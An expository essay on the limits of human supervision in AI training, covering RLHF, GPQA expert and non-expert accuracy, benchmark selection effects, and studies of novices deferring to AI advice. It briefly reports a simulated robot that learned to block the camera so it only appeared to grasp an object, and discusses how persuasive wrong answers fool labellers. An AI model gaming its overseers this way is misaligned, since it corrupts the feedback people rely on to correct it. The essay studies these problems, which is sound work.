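# What Non-Expert Accuracy on Expert-Level Questions Shows About the Limits of Human Supervision

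## Why labelling hard questions is a problem for training AI

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on human judgement to shape how those models behave. A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. It gains a lot of knowledge this way but does not yet answer questions reliably, so developers pay people to write good answers, approve or reject the model's answers, or choose the one they prefer from several. People who do this work, whether to train a model or to assess one, are called labellers.

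Training a model on human labels works as long as the labeller can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is often doubtful on hard questions. A labeller who knows no chemistry may read two confident explanations of a reaction and prefer the better written one. Training will then push the model towards well-written answers, whether or not they are true.

### How a judgement becomes training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without showing them the score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and picked the clip that looked closer to the goal, typically in three to five seconds. A separate neural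 network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the program then practised against the reward model's predictions instead of waiting for a person. This made the method practical because people had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which a labeller can recognise immediately but would struggle to demonstrate by controlling the robot's joints.

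*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. The reward model gives each output a score, and the difference between two scores gives the estimated log odds that a contractor would prefer one output to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a difference of about 2.2 means odds of nine to one. Finally, the language model generated answers to further prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards answers with high scores. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way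 to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The labellers are this process's only source of information about whether an answer is true. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to consider truthfulness and found that they agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, a rate the team considered quite high. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two labellers will also agree if the same wrong answer fools them both.

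Christiano and colleagues allowed for some mistakes by fitting their reward model on the assumption that a labeller responds at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. This is reasonable for a labeller whose attention slips, because such errors point in no particular direction and mostly average out over enough comparisons. The assumption is much less suitable for a labeller who cannot tell which answer is right, because that person probably favours the same kind of answer each time, such as the more confident one. A reward model that imitates their choices will learn this bias as if it were part of the goal.

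Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model learns from human approval rather than from actual quality, so training can exploit any difference between the two. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of the backflip work, describes an early example. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if the robot was grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help labellers judge depth. It is less obvious what would help a labeller judge an answer about quantum chemistry.

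RLHF is now one of several components of this stage of training, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Developers can reward correctness directly where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. They also use other models as judges, which costs less than a cent per judgement, compared with a dollar or more for a human one. Human labellers are still needed for hard questions, and these changes may concentrate their work there. Lambert reports research in which the best results came from sending most comparisons to an AI judge and a set of challenging ones to people, and lists difficult tasks at the frontier of model performance among the main current uses of human data. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI judgements their latest models learn from.

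### Scalable oversight

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), although the paper's concern was slightly different from the one people now associate with the term. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The user wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend hours inspecting the result of every training attempt, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. Scalable oversight in this original sense means making good use of a limited number of careful judgements, which the user is able to make but often doesn't have time for.

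Later writers broadened the term "scalable oversight". Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, describe it as the problem of rewarding a model properly when it is hard to assess whether its outputs are correct, and trace this reading to the 2016 paper. The term now usually covers methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the model knows more than its supervisor. Most of these methods are still at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which gives both the 2016 and 2022 definitions, reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using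 such protocols in production.

If judgement is merely expensive, more money helps, and so does choosing carefully which outputs to show people. But buying more of the same judgement does not help if the labeller cannot tell whether an answer is right. Casper and colleagues draw roughly this distinction. They class mistakes that come from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and the difficulty of evaluating hard tasks as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. Their evidence includes an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people looking for critical errors in model-written summaries missed more than half of them, even with no time limit.

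There is also reason to expect the problem to grow. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on preferences, points out in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that AI progress lets models do harder tasks but doesn't let people reliably evaluate harder ones. Leike expects RLHF to start failing around the point where models can do tasks that are too hard for people to reliably evaluate.

### Missing knowledge and missing time

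In this line of research, a non-expert is a capable person who lacks the knowledge or the time needed to answer a given question. The term is relative to the question, so a physics professor is a non-expert on most biology questions, and on questions about any novel they have had only five minutes to read.

Experimenters can deliberately create situations in which people lack the knowledge or the time to answer a question well. To remove knowledge, they give graduate-level science questions to skilled people from other fields, who may search the web (the GPQA dataset). To remove time, they ask about a document too long for the reader to finish (the QuALITY dataset). Bowman and colleagues used one task of each kind. Their participants answered specialised exam questions, and had five minutes to answer questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes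 to read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same two problems in supervising AI agents, which may act faster than a person can review their work or operate outside the reviewer's expertise.

A shortage of time and a shortage of knowledge probably call for different kinds of help. A hurried reader knows the answer is in the pages they have not read, and can confirm a quoted passage in seconds once somebody points to it. Someone who doesn't know the relevant chemistry may not know what to look up, or recognise the answer when they find it. The distinction is not sharp, though, because enough years of study would supply the missing knowledge, and Casper and colleagues note that a labeller short of time has in effect seen only part of the evidence.

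Questions can also be hard in ways other than these two. Hase and colleagues include both in a longer list, along with questions on which people of similar expertise disagree even though an objective answer exists, and questions that experts know how to settle but only at great cost, for instance by running an experiment. More reading time and a better-qualified labeller would do little to help label these other kinds.

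### Answering, checking and choosing

Exam accuracy measures how well someone answers a question from scratch. Labellers sometimes have to do that, as OpenAI's contractors did when they wrote example answers. More often, they must decide whether a model's output is good enough. The same is true once a model is in use, when the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes. A labeller may also have to choose between rival arguments. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers, and the judge assesses their arguments rather than the underlying task, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*.

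Much of RLHF rests on the hope that checking is easier than answering. According to Lambert, one of the core intuitions behind preference data is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. It is plainly easier to judge a backflip than to perform one, and anyone can verify a completed sudoku in a minute. This is much less clear for a hard science question with four options, because confirming that option B is correct may take the same calculation needed to arrive at B. The proposed answer also comes with an explanation, and a plausible explanation can lead a labeller to drop a justified doubt. So a person's accuracy at answering alone could understate or overstate how well they check answers.

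An ordinary preference label also marks an answer only as better than the others shown, as Lambert notes, and all of them may be wrong.

### Keeping score

To measure accuracy, researchers need an answer they treat as correct, called the gold label. On hard questions, it normally comes from experts who wrote or reviewed the question, so it can be wrong. The expert gap is expert accuracy minus non-expert accuracy on the same questions. If experts get 80% right and non-experts 40%, the gap is 40 percentage points.

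Checking answers needs its own measures. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a labeller approves, and the catch rate is the share of wrong answers that they reject, so the two add up to 100%. If a model gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and the labeller approves 12 of those 30, the false positive rate is 40% and the catch rate is 60%.

It matters that both rates leave the right answers out of the count. A labeller who approves everything without reading it will be right about 70 of those 100 answers and will have caught nothing. If a better model comes along and gets 95 right, the same labeller's verdicts become 95% accurate, with a catch rate still at zero. (Rejecting everything gives a perfect catch rate, so one also has to ask how many right answers the labeller turned away.)

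Raw accuracy on multiple-choice questions has a different defect, which is that blind guessing earns marks. Chance-corrected accuracy removes them. If a is the share of questions answered correctly and k the number of options, it is

(a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Take an invented case in which someone gets 40% right with four options. Guessing alone would give 25%, the person is 15 points above that, and the most they could have been above it is 75 points. Their chance-corrected accuracy is 0.15 / 0.75, or 0.20. The correction is most useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options: 55% on four options and 70% on two look far apart, and both come to 0.40.

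The formula assumes that a person knows the answer to a share p of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Their accuracy is then p + (1 − p)/k on average, and solving for p gives the expression above. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* describes an equivalent method that examiners use, called formula scoring, which gives one point for each right answer and deducts 1/(k − 1) for each wrong one. In the invented case, this gives 0.40 − 0.60/3, which is again 0.20.

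According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, critics have objected to the true-or-false version of this correction since its publication in 1920, chiefly because it assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly. People can also have partial knowledge, which raises their corrected score. *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items* points out that someone who can rule out all but two options has an even chance of being right. On a four-option test, that person would get a corrected score of 0.33 on average without knowing a single answer outright.

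Tempting wrong options can instead make chance-corrected accuracy understate what people know, and on expert-level questions this may be the more serious problem. On a four-option test, a person who knows one answer in five and picks a tempting wrong option on the rest gets 20% right, which the formula converts to about −0.07. Chance-corrected accuracy is therefore safer as a common scale for comparing tests than as an estimate of how much a person knows.

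### From failed exams to untrustworthy labels

These measurements are of interest because of the argument that, since non-experts fail these questions, human labels cannot be trusted on hard data. Some people already accept that conclusion, at least for certain kinds of work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) holds that human approval does not indicate correctness on the hard-to-supervise parts of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend).

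Part of the argument is true by definition, since Hase and colleagues define hard data by people's ability to label it correctly. The rest is empirical and could be wrong in several ways. Someone who cannot answer a question may still catch a wrong answer to it, especially if an assistant or an opposing advocate points out the evidence. Bad labels may harm training less than you would expect from their number, or more if the errors are all biased in the same direction. And accuracy on multiple-choice science questions may be a poor guide to the judgements that matter most for safety, such as whether a model has been honest, which often have no gold label to score answers against.

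## Skilled non-experts with web access on graduate-level science questions

Claims about non-experts and hard questions usually rely on GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of science exam questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. A question is Google-proof if a capable person from another field cannot find the answer by searching the web. Rein and colleagues tested this by paying such people to try.

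*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) restates the main results from GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each written by an expert in the field. Skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with unrestricted web access. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly.

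### Writing and testing the questions

An expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it. The writer could then revise the question once before a third expert tried it. The experts' answers tested whether the question had a single defensible answer, since people who know the field should independently choose the same option. Three non-experts also attempted each question, to test whether it required specialist knowledge. The team offered the non-experts large bonuses for correct answers, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain their score.

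Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a page of test results for AI models, includes some example questions that show why a search engine may be of little use. In one, a chemist leaving the lab complains that their compounds are "on top of each other", and the reader has to say what this most likely means. The answer is that the compounds have similar polarities, so they end up in nearly the same place in chromatography, a technique for separating mixtures. Someone who takes the remark literally may well choose the option about molecules bonding to each other. Half an hour of reading about chromatography would correct this mistake, but only someone who realised that the remark was about chromatography would know to look it up.

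### What the scores amount to

Corrected for chance, the non-experts' 34% accuracy becomes a score of 0.12, while the experts score 0.53. A person would average 34% if they knew the answer to about one question in eight and guessed on the rest. Someone who knew no answers but could always rule out one wrong option would do almost as well, because a guess among three options is right 33% of the time. The non-experts' average is compatible with either kind of labeller, but the first is reliable on some questions and might be able to say which ones, whereas the second is never much better than a guess.

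The expert gap is 31 percentage points. Many papers also quote a higher expert score of 74%, which is adjusted for mistakes. The experts disagreed with the gold label 35% of the time, and the team found that in about a quarter of these cases the expert had admitted or described their own mistake in a written response. Adding these cases, about 9% of the total, to the experts' 65% accuracy gives 74%, or 0.65 after correcting for chance. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the adjustment as discounting questions that the experts found to be flawed, which would attribute the mistakes to the questions instead of the experts.

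The adjusted score is probably a better guide to what careful experts can do. It is less suitable for measuring the gap between experts and non-experts, because the non-experts received no similar credit for their slips. Both expert scores cover all the questions collected before filtering, so the experts probably did somewhat better on the 448 questions in the main set.

### How selection lowers scores on the Diamond subset

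Most reports of how AI models do on GPQA use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The subset includes questions that both expert testers answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. It also includes questions that one expert got right and the other missed through a clear mistake. Three non-experts tried each question, so "most" means that at most one of them was right, which is how Vals AI states the rule.

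Diamond is a good test for models because its questions are hard and probably have sound answers. But the original non-experts' scores on Diamond are close to useless as a measure of what non-experts can do. The team picked the questions partly because these people had answered them incorrectly, and some of those wrong answers will have been bad luck.

An invented case shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that all the questions are equally hard and that each of three people has an independent 34% chance of getting any one of them right. All three miss a question with probability 0.66³, or about 0.287. Exactly one of them gets it right with probability 3 × 0.34 × 0.66², or about 0.444. The filter therefore keeps about 73% of the questions. On the ones it keeps, average accuracy is

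(0.444 / 3) / (0.287 + 0.444) ≈ 0.20

On the questions the filter keeps, the same people who scored 34% overall appear to score 20%, which is worse than guessing. On the questions it discards, they appear to score about 72%. All the questions in this example are equally hard, so the questions themselves don't explain the difference. A fourth person with the same ability would score 34% on both sets. Three people guessing blindly would score 17% on the questions the filter keeps.

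Real questions vary in difficulty, so the filter will have picked out some that are harder for everyone without the right training. A new group of non-experts would therefore probably score below 34% on Diamond, and perhaps below 25% if the wrong options are tempting enough. But selection alone should give the original group a score of around 20%, so that score is not evidence that the questions mislead people.

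Sources sometimes report the full collection's figures as the subset's. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another page of model scores, gives 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on the 198 Diamond questions. The 34% can't be right for the original participants. If at most one non-expert in three answered each question correctly, their average cannot exceed 33.3%.

Selection distorts the experts' scores in the opposite direction. If the team keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly, the experts' accuracy on those questions is 100%, even if some of their answers were lucky guesses. A fair expert baseline therefore needs new experts. OpenAI recruited some when it tested o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 outscored them. According to a news report quoted in Human Progress'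 *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, the experts, who had PhDs, scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%.

People with doctorates missed about three in ten of the questions that two earlier experts had mostly got right. Some of the drop could be because the questions matched their specialties less closely, since a PhD in chemistry covers only a small part of chemistry, and selection probably accounts for much of the rest.

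### What expert disagreement says about the gold labels

When an expert disagrees with the gold label, either one may be wrong. If experts never made mistakes, their score of 65% would mean that 35% of the questions had wrong labels or no clear answer. Adjusting for mistakes the experts admitted lowers this to 26%. The true rate of bad questions is probably lower still, because experts also make mistakes they never notice, and two people in the same field can know different things. Hase and colleagues, who cite GPQA as evidence that hard data is hard to label, put expert error rates as high as 40% on some specialised physics problems.

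Keeping only the questions on which two experts both agree with the gold label removes many wrong labels, though how many depends on whether the experts' errors are independent. In another invented case, 20 of every 100 questions have the wrong gold label. Each expert chooses the right option on 75% of the 80 sound questions and matches the wrong label on 25% of the mislabelled ones, so each agrees with the gold label 65% of the time overall, as GPQA's experts did. If their errors are independent, both experts agree with the label on 45 of the sound questions (80 × 0.75²) and 1.25 of the mislabelled ones (20 × 0.25²). The filter would then cut the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 3%.

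Now suppose that the wrong labels come from a misconception common in the field, so that an expert shares it half the time. Overall agreement then stays at 65% only if experts are right on about 69% of the sound questions. The same filter leaves about 12% of labels wrong, because a second expert's agreement is much weaker evidence when both experts may share a misconception.

Later checks suggest that Diamond is closer to the first case. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions, some with deliberate errors, new experts reviewed the Diamond questions. They disagreed with the question writers on seven of the 198 (3.5%), which the team marked as unreliable and left out. For several of these, one of the original GPQA experts had already expressed doubt about the answer. The number of wrong answers could be lower than seven, or higher if the new experts shared some of the writers'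 mistakes.

If the 3.5% figure is roughly right, bad labels explain only a small part of why OpenAI's experts missed 30%, and most of the misses were the experts' own mistakes. Hiring people with doctorates is therefore not enough to get reliable labels on questions like these. A developer would need several experts per question, experts in exactly the right speciality, or a way for experts to discover their mistakes.

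### Models now outscore the experts

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, according to Zollicoffer and colleagues. This was a little above the non-experts' 34% on the full collection and well below the experts' score. Models have since passed both groups.

| Who answered | Questions | Accuracy | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web access | Full collection | 34% | 0.12 |
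| Experts | Full collection | 65% | 0.53 |
| Experts, discounting mistakes they recognised | Full collection | 74% | 0.65 |
| PhD experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | just under 70% | just under 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | Diamond | 39% | 0.19 |
| o1 | Diamond | 78% | 0.71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Diamond | 96.3% | 0.95 |

The last score comes from Artificial Analysis, which ran the test itself. In Vals AI's results, which run to September 2026, the top three models score between 94.7% and 95.5%, and GPT OSS 120B, which anyone can download, scores 78.5%. In the same results, o1 scores 73.2%, somewhat below the 78% OpenAI reported. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also calls GPQA saturated.

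A model that answered 191 questions correctly and disagreed with all seven disputed labels would score 96.5%, so the best models are now about as accurate as the answer key can measure. The questions they miss are not necessarily the disputed ones. A model can also gain marks on a bad question by choosing the writer's wrong answer, for instance because it has learned a common misconception. Close to the ceiling, a higher score may partly reflect skill at predicting the writer's mistakes.

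Some scores also depend on how the tester handles refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer many science questions under the company's safety policies. Vals AI had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those questions, for a score of 93.18%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score falls to 55.56% if refusals count as failures. That drop has little to do with the model's ability in chemistry.

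GPQA's questions have been public since 2023, so some may have been in models' training data. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem by using 50 research problems with unpublished answers, which the team requested from specialists in theoretical physics. Some contributors had used AI tools while working on their problems, so the team could not rule out every leak. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and an expert in a neighbouring speciality considerably longer. The answers are numbers or expressions that nobody could plausibly guess. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web search it got 46.

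Astra scored lower in the first round of marking because the team counted several more of its answers as errors when they differed from the specialists' own. When the specialists rechecked these problems, they found subtle errors in their original solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. The only problem Astra failed was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it, and the team concedes that the intended solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

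These careful specialists chose problems from their own field, often by adapting calculations from their own recent papers, and some of their answers were still wrong. A developer who used the original solutions to train a model would have penalised correct physics. The specialists could settle each dispute once they knew where to look, which is encouraging for human supervision. But they knew where to look because a model had disagreed with them, and such disagreement cannot expose an error that the model and the specialist share.

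Very few people could have done this checking. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, and point out that a specialist in one may not know the terminology of another. Almost everyone, including the contributors, is a non-expert on almost all of the problems.

Epoch AI suggests measuring performance beyond the level of human experts with unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance. This helps less with biology questions that no program can check, where the reference answer still has to come from a person or an experiment.

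### What 34% says about labelling

GPQA's question writers aimed for questions that a web search couldn't answer. The 34% accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of how accurately capable outsiders answer expert-level questions in general, since a search would settle many of the questions that a labeller meets at work. It may also overstate how well labellers would do on questions this hard, because the non-experts had half an hour and the chance of a bonus, and few labelling jobs offer either. A determined novice could still spend much longer than half an hour.

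The physics problems show more clearly why the web is of limited use to an outsider. One requires a calculation about black holes in four dimensions, and a natural first step is to find a published paper that does the same calculation in five. Two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the right paper but used its formulas without adapting them. Chandra and colleagues list this among errors, some of which would have been obvious to a human expert. A non-expert who checked the formulas against the paper would see that they matched and might reasonably feel reassured.

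The distribution of wrong answers also matters, and average accuracy doesn't show it. Suppose that on every question 34% of non-experts choose the right option and the other 66% split evenly, with 22% on each wrong one. Each person is a poor labeller, but a vote among several hundred of them would almost always pick the right option. If most people instead choose the same tempting wrong option on most questions, and the average comes from a minority of questions they find easy, a larger vote only makes the wrong answer look more certain on those harder questions. GPQA had three non-experts per question, too few to show much about any particular question.

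Perhaps the largest difference from ordinary labelling is that GPQA's participants had only a question, four options and a browser, with no proposed solution to check. A solution can make the job much easier. Another of Vals AI's examples asks how far apart two energy levels must be for a physicist to distinguish them, given how long each state lasts. A non-expert may have no idea where to begin. But if a solution explains that a short-lived state has a blurred energy, and that the blur is roughly a known constant divided by the lifetime, they could look up the rule, do the division and compare the result with the options in a few minutes. The blur comes to less than a millionth of an electronvolt, and only one of the four options is larger.

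The same kind of explanation can also lead a labeller to miss an error. *FindTheFlaws* asked its experts to write incorrect solutions to the Diamond questions that would convince somebody with limited scientific training. The errors had to be subtle enough that such a reader would not find them by looking up the formulas and definitions online or checking the arithmetic with a calculator. In the energy-level example, the formula and the division would both be correct, and the mistake might be in a reason for ignoring the shorter-lived of the two states.

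## Whether more time or an AI assistant closes the gap with experts

GPQA's non-experts scored 34% with a browser and about half an hour per question, but they may have run out of time. If the missing knowledge is on the web, they might find it in an afternoon, or much sooner with an AI assistant. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities on expert-level biology questions in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

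Only ten people produced the results on written questions. Most had studied subjects like English, film, psychology or sociology. They alternated between tasks on which they could use the web but no AI, and tasks on which they could also use several language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since everyone worked in both conditions, differences in ability between people can't explain the difference in scores. But ten people is few, and the results may partly reflect how these ten happened to use the models. (Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did coding tasks, usually one each and in a single condition.)

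Novices had up to 90 minutes per question on most of the written sets and four to six hours on two of them. Every 30 minutes they submitted their best guess and rated their confidence. They stopped when time ran out or when they judged they had made no real progress since their last submission. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. So even on the sets with a 90-minute limit, novices could work at least three times as long as the experts.

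### Scores with and without models

Access to language models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half, after statistical adjustment across all the tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Novices with models outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, 0.277 to 0.222, and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 0.413 to 0.310. With the web alone, novices scored 0.051 and 0.104 on these tests. On a set of molecular biology questions, experts outscored novices with models, 0.325 to 0.253, but models working alone scored 0.492. Models alone also did best on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, where they scored 0.605 and novices with models scored 0.422.

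The experts had much less time than the novices and no AI, so the results do not show that the novices had become better virologists. However, at least some of the experts had easier assignments, because the expert figure for the pathogen test comes from subsets of questions matched to each expert's speciality, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer language model.

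### Why the scores look so low

Even the experts' scores are far below the 65% that experts scored on GPQA, in large part because of the scoring. Each question in the virology, pathogen and molecular biology sets lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

Suppose a question has seven statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, so they get the whole question right with probability q⁷. Someone who flips a coin for each statement would get one question in 128 right on average. The score of 0.051 for novices with only the web corresponds to judging about 65% of statements correctly, the experts' 0.222 to 81%, and the 0.277 for novices with models to 83%.

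Real statements vary in difficulty and people's errors are not independent, so these percentages are only illustrative. But they show why 5% on this test shouldn't be compared with 34% on four-option questions. Correcting for chance doesn't fix the comparison, because the correction removes marks gained by guessing, and guessing earns almost no marks on this test.

Comparisons within one question set are safer because everyone is marked by the same all-or-nothing rule, although the rule enlarges the differences. In the example, 65% and 83% accuracy on statements become 5% and 28% on questions. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections a person would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. By this measure, novices with models were closer to the right answer at every checkpoint, so their advantage does not come from all-or-nothing marking.

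### What extra time was worth

Novices' scores stayed largely flat between checkpoints when they had only the web, but rose over time on most of the question sets when they had AI models. The marking may again account for some of the flatness, since a person who goes from three wrong selections to one has learned something but still scores zero.

But the participants' own notes suggest that many were stuck for reasons that another hour would not fix. One wrote that the available resources were "far too complex for me to understand". Another had no background knowledge to narrow the search and could only start sifting through papers. Someone on a coding task watched an entire video course to find out what a standard piece of software was doing. These people had time left but lacked the knowledge to pick a useful source or follow it.

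The study's longest task supports this reading. Participants had up to 13 hours, and the team gave everyone the most important paper at the start. Those with only the web scored 0.582 and those with models scored 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper changed the job from finding the right literature to interpreting it. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single task and the participants had scientific or technical backgrounds, but it suggests that having the right document may help a non-expert more than several more hours of searching.

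Having only half an hour was therefore probably not the main thing holding back GPQA's non-experts. This inference is loose, because they were more highly trained than Zhang and colleagues' ten participants. They could also earn large bonuses, whereas most people answering the written biology questions received an hourly wage regardless of their score. Given a free afternoon, a physicist might make progress on a chemistry question that would defeat a film graduate. We also can't infer much from 90 minutes of searching about what a month of study would do.

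### Confidence

Using only the labels that weak labellers felt sure about would have worked badly here. When novices reported 100% confidence, they were right about 35% of the time with only the web and about 45% of the time with models. Exact-match marking makes this look somewhat worse than it is, because an answer with one bad selection counts as a complete failure.

Above 40% stated confidence, novices with models were right more often than equally confident novices with only web access. This is better calibration, as Zhang and colleagues say, but some of the improvement may simply follow from higher accuracy. A person who always reports 100% confidence becomes better calibrated whenever their accuracy rises, even if they are no better at knowing when to doubt themselves. Novices with models also gave far more ratings near the top of the scale, so they may well have given more wrong answers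 with full confidence than the web-only group, even though a smaller share of their fully confident answers was wrong.

Fernandes and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. AI help raised scores by about three points, but participants overestimated their performance by about four points, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026).

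### Scoring well by deferring

Someone who pastes a question into a good model and copies out the answer will do well on a test. They will not have supervised the model, because they would have copied a wrong answer just as readily. Suppose the model is right on a share a of the questions. The person using it is right on a share k of those questions, and on a share c of the questions the model gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is

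a × k + (1 − a) × c

A person who defers completely to the model keeps all of its right answers (k = 1) and corrects none of its wrong ones (c = 0), so their score equals the model's accuracy, a. If the model is right 70% of the time, they score 70%. A more sceptical person who keeps 90% of the right answers and corrects 23% of the wrong ones also scores 70%. The developer can't tell the two apart from the overall score, even though only the sceptic has told them anything about the model's mistakes.

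Several findings suggest that deference explains a good part of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' overall scores. Novices with models often did worse than the models alone, people who deferred more tended to score better, and about 80% of participants with models asked for direct answers to key questions. About 83% also tried to verify what a model had told them, which is encouraging, though that figure counts attempts whether or not they succeeded. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other and checked other sources to settle the matter, which is a reasonable way to supervise two models as long as they don't make the same mistake.

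Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, is the most promising exception. Novices with models scored 0.278 on it, while the best model alone scored 0.211 and the average model 0.107. We would expect this pattern if the people added something that the models lacked. However, a few participants found the exact questions posted online, and the team stopped collecting data on this set early. The set also had only 18 questions, so with one answer to each, a single question changes the score by more than five percentage points, which is most of the lead over the best model.

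*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for people and an AI model. The study recruited fact-checkers from an online platform and asked them to spend no more than about ten minutes on each question. On GPQA Diamond, the fact-checkers scored 38.3% and GPT-5-mini scored 68.2%. The fact-checkers' score is higher than one would expect from non-experts on questions chosen because other non-experts had missed them. But they could use AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, and the correct option always appeared first, so their score is not a clean measure of what non-experts know.

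The more useful result comes from 122 questions, from several test sets, on which the model was least confident. When participants saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. That sounds like successful teamwork until one splits the questions by whether the model was right:

| | Questions | People alone | People shown the model's answers |
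|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The 17-point gain on questions the model got right accounts for about two thirds of the overall improvement. The gain on the other questions is small enough to be chance, and some of it may come from people copying the model's second suggestion. Participants had a limited ability to tell when the model was wrong. They adopted a suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong.

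Other experiments found even more deference. Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* describes one by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave with 359 participants, who followed a chatbot's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions about minor visual details in films that their AI got wrong, and let participants decline to answer any of them. According to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, people were right 27.5% of the time on their own and 9.2% of the time with access to the AI. In the paper's first experiment, access to the AI cut the share of questions they declined from 36% to 6%. Across the experiments, it nearly doubled their confidence. This is perhaps the most worrying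 effect for labelling, because a developer can send a question marked "I don't know" to someone better qualified, but has no such signal to keep a confident wrong answer out of the training data.

People who know more about the subject seem to do better with AI assistance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced trivia players committed to an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. The teams abandoned a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in only 1.7% of cases. When neither the players nor the AI had started with the right answer, the teams reached it 5.5% of the time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that legal reviewers with an assistant generally outperformed both unassisted reviewers and the assistant alone, and caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Neither the trivia players nor the legal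 reviewers were novices in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

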